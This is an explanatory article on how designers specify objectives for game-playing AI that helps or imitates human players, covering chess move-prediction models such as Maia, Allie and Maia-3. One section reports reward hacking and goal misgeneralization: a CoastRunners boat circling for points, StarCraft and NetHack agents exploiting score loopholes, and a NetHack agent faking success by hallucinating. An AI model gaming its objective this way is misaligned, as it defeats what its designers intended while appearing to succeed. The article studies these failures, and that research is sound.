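# Specifying objectives for game-playing AI that assists or imitates human players

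## How a trained game player chooses actions, and what changes when winning is not the goal

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games, from chess and Go to video games such as Minecraft. Most of its famous programs learned to win or to score as many points as possible, and in chess and Go they have long been stronger than any human. A smaller line of research trains programs to assist human players, as teammates or helpers, or to imitate them, errors included. Programs that imitate humans let people practice against a believable opponent or study the mistakes that players of a given strength make.

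To build a program that assists or imitates a player, designers must replace winning with another quantity that a computer can maximize or minimize. This quantity is the program's objective, while the intended goal is what the designers or the player actually wanted. The two nearly coincide in ordinary chess. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, points out that if we ignore draws, a chess player's preferences can be written in one line as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Nobody has such a line for "help this player" or "play like this player", so designers have to invent one, and it may capture the intended goal badly.

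### From a position to a move

Most of these programs are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) applies the field's terms to board games. A board position is a state, a move is an action, and the score of a finished game is the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each available action. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

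Since chess gives a reward only at the end of the game, a program also needs to estimate a position's value, the total reward to expect from there on. A player who is winning but has not yet won is in a position with zero reward but high value. Value also depends on who makes the remaining moves, so the same position can have a high value for a grandmaster and a very low one for a beginner. This is why textbooks write value as V^π(s), the value of state s under policy π.

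AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, chooses moves by combining a single neural network with a tree search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a number that estimates the result of the game. The search simulates many possible continuations and compares where they lead. It favors moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. AlphaZero tends to play the moves it has simulated most.

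AlphaZero generated its training games through self-play, playing against itself from a network with random settings. Each game ended with a result of −1, 0 or +1, set by the rules. Training then moved the network's estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search had made. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better choices to copy. After four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time.

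Nothing in this procedure refers to a person. The board determines the result, and AlphaZero plays both the opponent's moves and the moves that follow up on its own. Making the program stronger or weaker therefore does not make it more helpful or more humanlike, except by luck.

Behavior cloning is the most direct way to use human play in training. It takes records of human games, which pair each position with the move someone played, and adjusts the policy to predict that move. The method needs no reward, and if most people make the same blunder in a position, predicting that blunder counts as correct.

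### One position, three objectives

These objectives can favor different moves in the same position. Suppose a chess player has three sensible moves. Move A looks natural and leads to an even game. Move B is a little better and easy to follow up. Move C starts a sharp attack that works only if the next several moves are precise.

| Move | Share of people who play it | Wins if an expert continues | Wins if a weaker partner continues |
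|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 35% | 56% | 54% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 40% |

A program built to win plays C, because it evaluates each move assuming that an expert (itself) will play the rest of the game. A program that imitates the most common human move plays A. A program that maximizes the result for the weaker partner, who is about to take over, plays B. Each program correctly picks the move with the highest value in its own column of the table.

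The right choice for a helper also depends on how likely the partner is to play out the rest of the game. If the expert does so with probability q, and the partner does so otherwise, then B wins 54 + 2q percent of the time and C wins 40 + 30q percent. The two are equal at q = ½, and above that C is the better move even for a helper. This assumes that the partner wants to win this game. A student who came to practice sharp attacks might prefer to play C and lose.

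*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes team chess games in which a coin flip before every move decided whether a strong program or a weak one would move for that side. The weak partner was Maia 1100, which imitates players from roughly the 20th percentile of the chess site Lichess. The usual strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The paper also tests a replacement for Leela that looked two moves ahead, one by each side, and averaged over the possible coin flips. Paired with Maia, this replacement scored 66.5% against Leela and Maia, counting a draw as half a win. Playing alone against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored 14%.

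The new program's own moves were worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move compared with 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia partner lost 4.21. Part of that gap came from the program helping its partner, and part came from it luring the opposing Maia into errors, so the 66.5% overstates how much it helped its partner. The partners were also all models of weak players, and it is an open question how real people would have done with the same program.

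### The boat that did not finish the race

The designers in these chess examples knew which column they were maximizing. In a classic case from another game, the designers thought they had one objective but had another. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent (a program that acts in an environment) trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

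The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish. Even so, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. This was a success as reinforcement learning, because the agent had found a policy that did very well on its objective.

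Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story alongside similar cases in *AI Finds A Way* and conclude that a reward cannot be judged apart from its environment. Giving points for targets along a course is a reasonable way to encourage racing, but not if the targets reappear. In their StarCraft II example, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regenerated. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring entries in a 2021 competition stayed near the entrance killing monsters because that raised the score more reliably than attempting the quest.

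Game-playing agents still exploit flaws in their objectives ten years after the boat example. Dharna and colleagues also describe a NetHack agent trained partly on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It was counted as succeeding 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a mold that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters appear as random other creatures until one appeared as the Oracle. Earlier, weaker agents had never found this trick. The problem has also spread beyond games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests language models for the same behavior in eight settings, three of which are coding tasks.

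OpenAI suggested several remedies in 2016, and the first was imitation. Nearly all humans would try to finish the course, so an agent that copied them would too. Nobody has to write down the intended goal, because the copied behavior already reflects it. But in the three-move position, an agent that copies the most common human move passes up two better ones.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Even an objective designed with more care than the one in CoastRunners can fail badly. Van Roy explains why a small error can be enough if it confuses reward with value. A chess player cares about the queen only because having it helps to win, so the queen has value, but keeping it is not itself a reward. A designer who gives points for keeping the queen confuses the two by treating a means of winning as an end.

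The underlying result comes from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which considers a mistaken reward made of (1 − β) parts true reward and β parts value, where β measures how badly the designer has mixed the two. The paper then defines a game with three states: a waiting area, a halfway point and a prize. Each attempt to leave the waiting area succeeds with a small probability ε. Each step spent at the halfway point gives a reward of −1, and from there the player can stay or move on to the prize. The prize gives a reward of M and sends the player back to the waiting area.

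Suppose the prize is worth 20 and ε is 1 in 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible rate. Now suppose the designer gives the halfway point a reward of +1 instead of −1, because reaching it usually means the prize is close. Going around the circuit now appears to earn 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while standing still at the halfway point appears to earn 1 per step. The best policy for the mistaken reward is therefore to stop there forever, which actually earns −1 per step, the lowest possible in this game. Any reward above roughly 0.2 at the halfway point has the same effect.

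Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed amount of blending, however slight, if the reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. Two features make the game this sensitive to blending. The state with the high reward is hard to revisit, and another state offers the prospect of high reward, gives little reward itself and is easy to stay in. The theorem covers only the three-state game. Marklund and colleagues expect the same result in richer environments with these two features, but they have not proved it, and they concede that their definition of blending is probably too strict for real cases.

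This matters for any program that learns its objective from people, because people often choose by value. Someone shown two short clips of play will tend to prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, even if neither clip contains any reward. A common method for learning rewards from such choices assumes that people add up only the reward inside each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if the clips are one step long and the data unlimited, this method returns the value function as the reward. They point to an agent trained on a learned reward of this kind in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

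A method from 1999 partly helps designers who write a reward by hand. It adds points for progress without changing which policies score best. It does not help a program whose reward came from human choices.

### Three places for the error

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways a system can end up pursuing something unintended. Its stated objective can be flawed (specification gaming), or it can learn a wrong goal that happened to fit its training (goal misgeneralization). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same distinction. A program that helps a person can also go wrong by having an inaccurate model of that person.

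In the CoastRunners case, the objective was wrong. More training does not fix a wrong objective, and the NetHack agent suggests that it can make the problem worse, since a more capable agent finds loopholes that a weaker one misses.

An assistant with the right objective can still choose badly if its human model is wrong. A human model is a policy that stands in for a person while the assistant trains. In the three-move position, a helper that assumes its partner is an expert will play C and expect to win 70% of the time. The partner actually wins 40% of the time after C, but would have won 54% after B. It is easy to assume too much skill. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft assistant to help players whose building plans it could not see. Their paper, *AssistanceZero*, compares eight human models with real people. After five minutes, the real players had finished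 42% of a house. Two models trained purely to build well had finished 96% and 97%, and they were also by far the worst at predicting what people would do next. The best model cloned from human play predicted people well but built too slowly, finishing 17%. A model that combined cloning with tree search finished 44%.

A roughly accurate human model may well be good enough, as long as it models the right sort of player. Hamade and colleagues paired their look-ahead program with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, but the program still assumed a generic player of similar rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it was still clearly ahead in 18 of the 23 cases. When they swapped in a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style, the programs designed for Maia lost. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human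 Models* (2022) also proves that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in a reward inferred from their actions grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

Finally, the objective and the human model may both be fine, but the policy may have learned to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it and skillfully made its way to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the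 training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Suppose a helper plays C beside a weaker partner. Its designers may have left winning as the objective, it may have modeled the partner as an expert, or it may have learned to attack because sharp attacks coincided with good results in all of its training games. These causes produce the same move but need very different fixes.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, shows how easily a faulty objective can be confused with poor learning. In its exercise, students change the reward for falling into a pit and watch the agent head straight for one. When the reward is +20, falling into the pit is the best choice under the rules, so the objective is at fault. When it is +5, the agent would do better to avoid the pit but has learned badly. The paper at first mistook the +5 case for a faulty reward.

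## Training a model to predict the moves people make

Before researchers trained chess programs to copy human moves, websites made beatable opponents by weakening strong engines (chess-playing programs).

### Weakening a strong engine

The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how far ahead it searches. A weakened Stockfish stops after a fixed number of half-moves (single moves by either player). Lichess offers eight such opponents, and people of most skill levels can find one they have a chance of beating.

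A chess engine can lose as often as a beginner but in different ways. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, on positions from real Lichess games. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's top choice is the move the person played, and grouped the positions by the players' ratings. Lichess estimates these ratings from game results, using a descendant of the Elo system. The average Lichess rating is about 1500, and a player with a 200-point advantage should win about 75% of the time.

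The 15 versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Depth 5 matched fewer moves than depth 1, and depths 11, 13 and 15 matched about the same number despite large differences in strength. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players'. The strongest version predicted beginners' moves best, even though it plays far better than a beginner.

A likely reason is that a program with a depth limit overlooks different things than a person does. A search five half-moves deep finds every trap within that range, however obscure, and nothing beyond it. A beginner may overlook a simple threat from a bishop in the far corner, yet know an opening ten moves deep. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) includes comments from people who had played against the paper's humanlike program. One player, rated 1139, complained that Stockfish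 at an easy setting makes bizarre and even catastrophic moves. A novice might miss a fork, this player wrote, but would never give up the queen for no reason.

Engines like Leela, which learn by self-play, can also be weakened by stopping their training early. The best version of Leela matched 46% of human moves, but none was clearly better at predicting one skill level than another. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Weakening an engine makes it win less often but does not give it the habits of any particular group of players.

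### From recorded games to a prediction

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, the family of programs that supplied the weak partners in the team chess experiments. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learns to copy the moves people made instead of the moves a tree search chooses.

The researchers sorted Lichess games from 2016 to 2019 into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each. They left out the fastest games and all moves made after either player's clock fell below 30 seconds, because people in a rush often move almost at random. This filter is part of the objective, because with it Maia learns what people do when they have at least a little time.

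Maia takes as input the previous 12 half-moves and the current board, encoded as a stack of 8 × 8 grids that mark where each type of piece stands. It outputs a probability for every legal move and predicts the most likely one, without tree search.

Training compares these probabilities with the move the person played, using a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For one position, the loss is

L = −ln p(m),

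where m is the move played and p(m) is the probability the network gave it. The loss is zero if the network was certain of the right move, and it grows without limit as p(m) approaches zero. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all positions as small as possible.

In the three-move position from the previous section, 55% of people play A, 35% play B and 10% play C. A network that outputs exactly these shares has an average loss of 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 2.30 = 0.93. Other outputs do worse:

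| Output for A, B and C | Average loss | Moves matched by the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, 35%, 10% | 0.93 | 55% |
| 35%, 55%, 10% | 1.02 | 35% |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.33 | 55% |

The lowest possible loss in this position is 0.93, which a network reaches when its probabilities equal the true shares. The excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between the true shares and the network's output, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is about 0.4 for the last row. That network is badly overconfident, but it matches moves as accurately as the perfect network because both rank A first. The network in the middle row ranks the wrong move first and still has a lower loss than the overconfident one. Researchers therefore often report perplexity alongside accuracy. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and it represents the number of equally likely moves the network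 is effectively choosing between. It is 2.5 for the first row and 3.8 for the last.

The loss doesn't depend on whether a move is good, so the best possible output would still give C 10% even if C were a terrible blunder. In practice, the network never receives the shares themselves, because most chess positions occur only once. Each example is a single position with a single move, so the network has to use similar positions to infer what people tend to do.

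### Maia and Maia-2

Each of Maia's nine networks was most accurate, at between about 51% and 53%, on players near the rating band it was trained on. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, matched 46% of moves, as many as the best version of Leela. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, although all the programs predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

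The nine networks learned separately, so their predictions are not consistent from one rating to the next. In the same position, they might predict the correct move at 1300, a blunder at 1400 and the correct move again at 1500, which is not how people improve. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each, which alters how the network weighs the features of the board.

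On its own test set, Maia-2 correctly predicted 53.25% of players' moves, while the best single Maia network predicted 51.39%. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%.

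Having one network also makes it possible to isolate the effect of rating on the predicted move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this by holding the position and the network fixed and varying only the rating category, which it sets to the same value for both players.

### Allie and Maia-3

Zhang and colleagues instead treated a chess game as text in their program, Allie. Each of the 1,968 possible moves is a token, the equivalent of a word, and a language-model network with 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers) predicts the next one. The researchers started with the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, then trained the network on 91 million fast games. Allie receives all the moves played so far, which imply the current position.

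Allie imitates people's thinking times and resignations as well as their moves. Besides the cross-entropy, its training loss includes the squared error in predicting how long the person thought and the squared error in predicting who won. Resigning is represented as another token. On the test games, Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the person had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the person had played on.

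Maia-3, from May 2026, again takes board positions as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its network, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each token records which piece, if any, stood on its square in the current position and in each of the previous seven. This takes 12 numbers per position, one for each type of piece in each color, or 96 in all. Two rating embeddings of 128 numbers each, one for the player and one for the opponent, bring the token's total to 352.

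Maia-3, like Allie, represents a player's rating by blending two learned embeddings, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong player. For a player with rating k, the weak embedding has a weight of (5000 − k)/5000 and the strong one has the rest, so a rating of 1500 gives a blend of 70% weak and 30% strong. Maia-2 instead sorts ratings into categories, so it treats players rated 1510 and 1590 as identical, and likewise all players above 2000. Tang and colleagues chose categories because style does not change in proportion to rating. Blending also allows for this, since the later layers of the network can respond to the blend in complicated ways.

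The tokens then exchange information through attention, which lets each square draw on the others to varying degrees. Language models usually treat nearby words as more closely related, but in chess a bishop can affect a square at the other end of a diagonal. Maia-3 therefore uses the whole board to calculate an adjustment that strengthens or weakens the link between each pair of squares. In one of the paper's examples, the adjustment links a rook to the squares a rook's move away. In a 5-million-parameter version, this raised accuracy to 55.4%, from 54.7% with a standard way of encoding position. Finally, the network scores every pair of starting and destination squares and turns the scores into move probabilities.

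Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. They tested it on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had selected from games played in 2022. The selection excludes the first ten half-moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
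|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million across nine networks | 51.6% |

*Matilda* (2026), a paper from June on imitating strong players, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. The most surprising result is that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI built as a general language model, predicted human moves better than Maia-2 when given the game as text. GPT-3.5 has thousands of times as many parameters as Maia-2 and may have learned from a great many recorded games, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

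Monroe and colleagues also trained the same type of network on games Leela had played against itself. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with an older one of about the same size. The same design can therefore be used to predict human players or to beat them, depending on whose moves it is trained to copy.

### What each input adds

Most of the models in the table answer the question "What would a person with this rating play here?" Each further input makes the question more specific. Suppose that half of the people who reach the three-move position have plenty of time and half are running out:

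| | Play A | Play B | Play C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Short of time | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone | 55% | 35% | 10% |

A model without the clock as an input can do no better than to predict A every time, which is right 55% of the time. A model with the clock as an input can predict B for the first group and A for the second, which is right 60% of the time. This improvement requires no more skill at chess, because it comes from making each prediction about a narrower group of people.

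In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) measured this effect by training three versions of one small network, with 15.3 million parameters in its full form. The first version received only the board and the ratings, and predicted 47.61% of moves correctly. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the time control (how much time the players start with) and the clock state raised it to 55.23%. This timing information improved accuracy at every rating level, by at least 2.06 percentage points.

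Past moves can help predict a player's next move, even though the best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position. Tang and colleagues left history out of Maia-2 partly because they thought its effect on human play was small, but people follow plans, and their earlier moves contain clues about what they are trying to do and how well they play. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained simple language models that receive only the last few moves and not the board. From the first 16 half-moves of a game, these models placed players in the correct one of seven rating groups 31.7% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing.

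Estimates of how much history improves accuracy vary widely. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found a gain of about 3 points for Maia. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions gave no further gain. Otter gained 5.24 points, but this probably overstates how much history would help a good model, because Otter's board-only version was unusually weak. History and clock together helped Otter most in the first ten half-moves, where they added 12.63 points. Tarun Kumar S attributes this to players' opening preferences. But so early in a game, nearly all of the previous moves can be inferred from the board, so the history may have compensated for a network that read the board poorly.

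Otter's 55.23% cannot be compared directly with Maia-3's 57.1% because the two come from different test sets. Otter's test positions come from slower games played in February 2025, include the openings, and are spread evenly over 11 rating brackets. The paper compares Otter only with Maia-2's published 53.25%, which comes from a third test set. Clock information would probably also help less on Maia-3's test positions, because they exclude moves made in the worst time trouble.

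### Predicting one particular player

A model can also learn from the games of a single person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the Maia network for players rated 1900 and fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on one player's games. Accuracy on that player's moves rose by more than 4 points on average, for good moves and serious blunders alike. They had not expected this to work much better than predicting by rating.

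These personal models could also identify players. Given one player's moves from 100 games, they picked the right player from a pool of 400 in 98% of cases. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone, so people's errors are partly individual, which a model of the average player at a given rating doesn't capture.

Fine-tuning needs many games from each player. It improved on ordinary Maia only for players with at least 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours to play. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have that many. With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse.

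In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games with a system called Maia4All. They started from Maia-2 and replaced its 11 rating categories with embeddings for individual players. They first trained this network on "prototype" players, who had long game records and covered all skill levels. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar style and blends their embeddings. Training then adjusts only this blend to fit the new player's games.

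With 20 games, accuracy on new players rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning Maia-2's rating embedding without the prototypes reached only 51.9%. Five hundred games added only another 0.4 points, so a new player's first 20 games seem to contain most of what this method can use. The method's gain is smaller than the 4 points from full fine-tuning, but the two figures come from different players and starting models.

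### Why no model can reach 100%

Even a perfect model of the three-move position would match only 55% of moves. The highest possible accuracy is the probability of the most likely move given the model's inputs, averaged over all positions. It could reach 100% only if everyone with the same inputs always played the same move. Tang and colleagues point out in both papers that even the same player does not always repeat a move when a position recurs. A person's choice depends partly on what they happen to notice, which game records do not contain.

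Nobody knows exactly how accurate move prediction can get, because most positions occur only once and researchers cannot count how often people choose each move. They can, however, check whether larger models still predict better. Doubling Allie's size raised its accuracy by 0.3 points, while halving its training data lowered it by 1.0. Maia-3 gained 1.7 points when it grew from 5 million to 79 million parameters.

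Monroe and colleagues divide the remaining error into a part that no model could remove (aleatoric uncertainty) and a part that a better model could (epistemic uncertainty). Weaker players choose simple moves but are inconsistent, and accuracy on their games seems to level off at about 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to model. Larger networks help several times as much for strong players as for weaker ones, and Maia-3's lead over Allie without search reaches 5 points at the highest levels. Monroe and colleagues recommend focusing future work on strong players, although they are unsure whether the ceiling on accuracy keeps rising above a rating of 2600, where their own model's accuracy falls.

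However, the amount of unavoidable error depends on the model's inputs. Maia-3 receives no clock information, so some of the apparent randomness in weak players' moves may come from time pressure. Otter gained 2.06 points from clock information even on players rated below 1100, the least predictable group in its test.

Accuracy also counts a near miss and an absurd guess as equally wrong. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes accuracy for ignoring the natural variation in human choices. Otter's top choice was wrong in almost 45% of positions, but the person's move was among its top five 91% of the time. Most of its misses were sensible alternatives. It did worst on blunders, predicting them less often than people made them.

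## Why a good predictor can play unlike any one person

A move predictor gives every legal move a probability, but a chess bot has to play one move. The training objective does not determine which one, so designers have to add a rule for choosing. That rule is a second specification decision, and it can change how strong and humanlike the bot is even if the network stays the same.

### From probabilities to a single move

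Suppose that in some position people find the right move 40% of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A network that has learned this perfectly outputs these probabilities. The bot could always play the most likely move, or it could sample, which means drawing a move at random according to the probabilities.

A setting called temperature, written τ, covers the range between these two rules. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favor the moves that were already likely, and as τ approaches zero, sampling turns into playing the top choice. At τ = 0.5, each probability is squared. The right move gets 0.16, each mistake gets 0.01, and the squares of all the moves add up to 0.22, so the bot finds the right move 0.16/0.22 = 73% of the time.

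| Rule | Plays the right move | Makes a mistake | Plays the same move as a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (τ = 1) | 40% | 60% | 22% |
| Sampling at τ = 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 32% |
| Top choice | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Plain sampling is the only rule that errs as often as people do, but it matches their moves least often because the bot and the person usually make different mistakes. A designer who chose the rule that best matched people's moves would get a bot that never errs in this position.

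The first Maia bots had a similar problem. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues told Lichess users in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each bot plays above the rating range of the games it learned from. They wrote that Maia 1100 is more like a committee of 1100-rated players than a single player, because the players' idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

Always choosing the move that people are most likely to play removes a mistake only when another move is more common. If 60% of people made the same mistake, a bot that sampled from the predicted moves would make it 60% of the time, and a bot that always played the top prediction would make it every time. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, which their networks predict people will stop playing at a rating of around 1500. A bot that always plays the top choice of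 a lower-rated network would play that move every time. Such a bot can make fewer mistakes than the people it copies but repeat its mistakes more predictably.

Sampling restores the rarer mistakes, but it doesn't make the bot play like a single person, because people's errors are partly individual, as the previous section described. The six mistakes in the example might be typical of six different kinds of player, and a bot that samples from the pool can make one kind of player's mistake and then another's a few moves later.

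### When imitators beat the players they copied

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when a network trained only to imitate can outperform everyone in its training data. It first proves that plain sampling cannot achieve this in an idealized setting where every player contributes equally to the data and the network learns the pooled probabilities perfectly. The network's average score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score.

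Lowering the temperature can change this, because it works like a majority vote. Suppose two players face positions that always offer ten moves, one of them right. The first player always finds the right move in openings and plays at random in endgames, and the second does the reverse. Each is right 55% of the time if openings and endgames are equally common. In every position, the pooled data give the right move 55% and each of the other nine moves 5%. Sampling from the pooled data is therefore also right 55% of the time, but picking the most common move is always right.

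To test the idea on real games, the researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. They estimated the networks' ratings from games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The network trained with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

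*Transcendence* attributes this failure to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, players in the 1500 data varied less in their moves than those in the 1000 data. The paper proposes that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but a 1500-rated player is not just a noisy 2000-rated one. Voting cancels random mistakes, but it cannot supply knowledge that most voters lack. The results fit this explanation, though three networks are too few to establish it.

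The benefit of a low temperature also varied by position. For the network limited to 1000, a low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move compared with plain sampling, and by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if the vote helps mostly by avoiding an occasional blunder.

Temperature can greatly affect a bot's strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), lowering the temperature of a chess network that plays without search raised its rating by 361 points. Designers can use temperature to adjust strength, but lowering it also makes the bot's moves less varied.

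### Matching the strength of human opponents

A humanlike sparring partner should win about half its games against people of the rating it imitates. Zhang and colleagues tested this for Allie, the program that treats chess games as text, in 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands, estimated each bot's strength within each band, and measured how far that estimate was from the opponents' average rating.

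| Bot | Average gap | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top choice (always set to 2500) | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Maia (the network nearest the opponent's rating) | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie with ordinary search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling worked well against weak players but left Allie more than 350 points too weak against the strongest. Maia played about 150 points above its 1100-rated opponents, as we would expect from the committee account. The researchers set the top-choice version of Allie to imitate a 2500-rated player against everyone, so its results do not isolate the effect of the selection rule. It still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400, so removing the randomness was not enough to make Allie play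 like an expert.

The imitators seem to lack calculation. Adaptive search simulates an average of 50 continuations per move, with more in positions where Allie predicts that a person would think longer. It made Allie about as strong as its opponents at nearly every level but barely changed its move-matching accuracy. Two bots can therefore score almost the same on that measure and differ greatly in how closely their strength matches an opponent's.

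A bot can also play at the right strength on average but at the wrong strength at a given moment. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a network based on Maia-3's design, one with the clock as an input and one without. They sampled moves from both at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to judge move quality. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the players blundered 11.6% of the time, the version with the clock 11.4%, and the version without it 9.5%.

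The version without the clock had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it was too weak when people had plenty of time and too strong when they were running out. To confirm that the clock caused the difference, Dziwniel and Lu gave the version with the clock false readings that showed plenty of time, and its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%. Overall, the two versions differed by just 0.73 points in move-matching accuracy.

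Timing can also make a bot easy to recognize. People in severe time trouble moved after 1.2 seconds on average, but a bot that followed the predictions of the version without the clock would take 3.1 seconds.

### Asking people to judge

Another way to measure human likeness is to ask people. Many of Allie's opponents said it played like a human, although some complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses when only one move made sense. But they all knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected their answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest a Turing test, in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person or a program.

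Researchers have run a test of this kind for a simpler skill, navigating a video game map. In the Human Navigation Turing Test, judges watch side-by-side videos of a person and an AI agent and choose the one that moves more like a human would in the real world. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) set out to build an agent that could pass this test.

Two earlier agents had failed. They were rewarded for reaching a target quickly without dying, regardless of how they moved. In recordings of these agents, Milani and colleagues noticed wild camera swings, frequent collisions with walls and spells of oddly slow movement. They changed the reward to penalize each of these faults. Hitting a wall, for example, lost the agent 0.05 points, while reaching the target earned it 1 point. Adding terms to a reward to guide behavior is called reward shaping. They also increased the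 number of available actions from 8 to 14 so that the agent could turn more smoothly.

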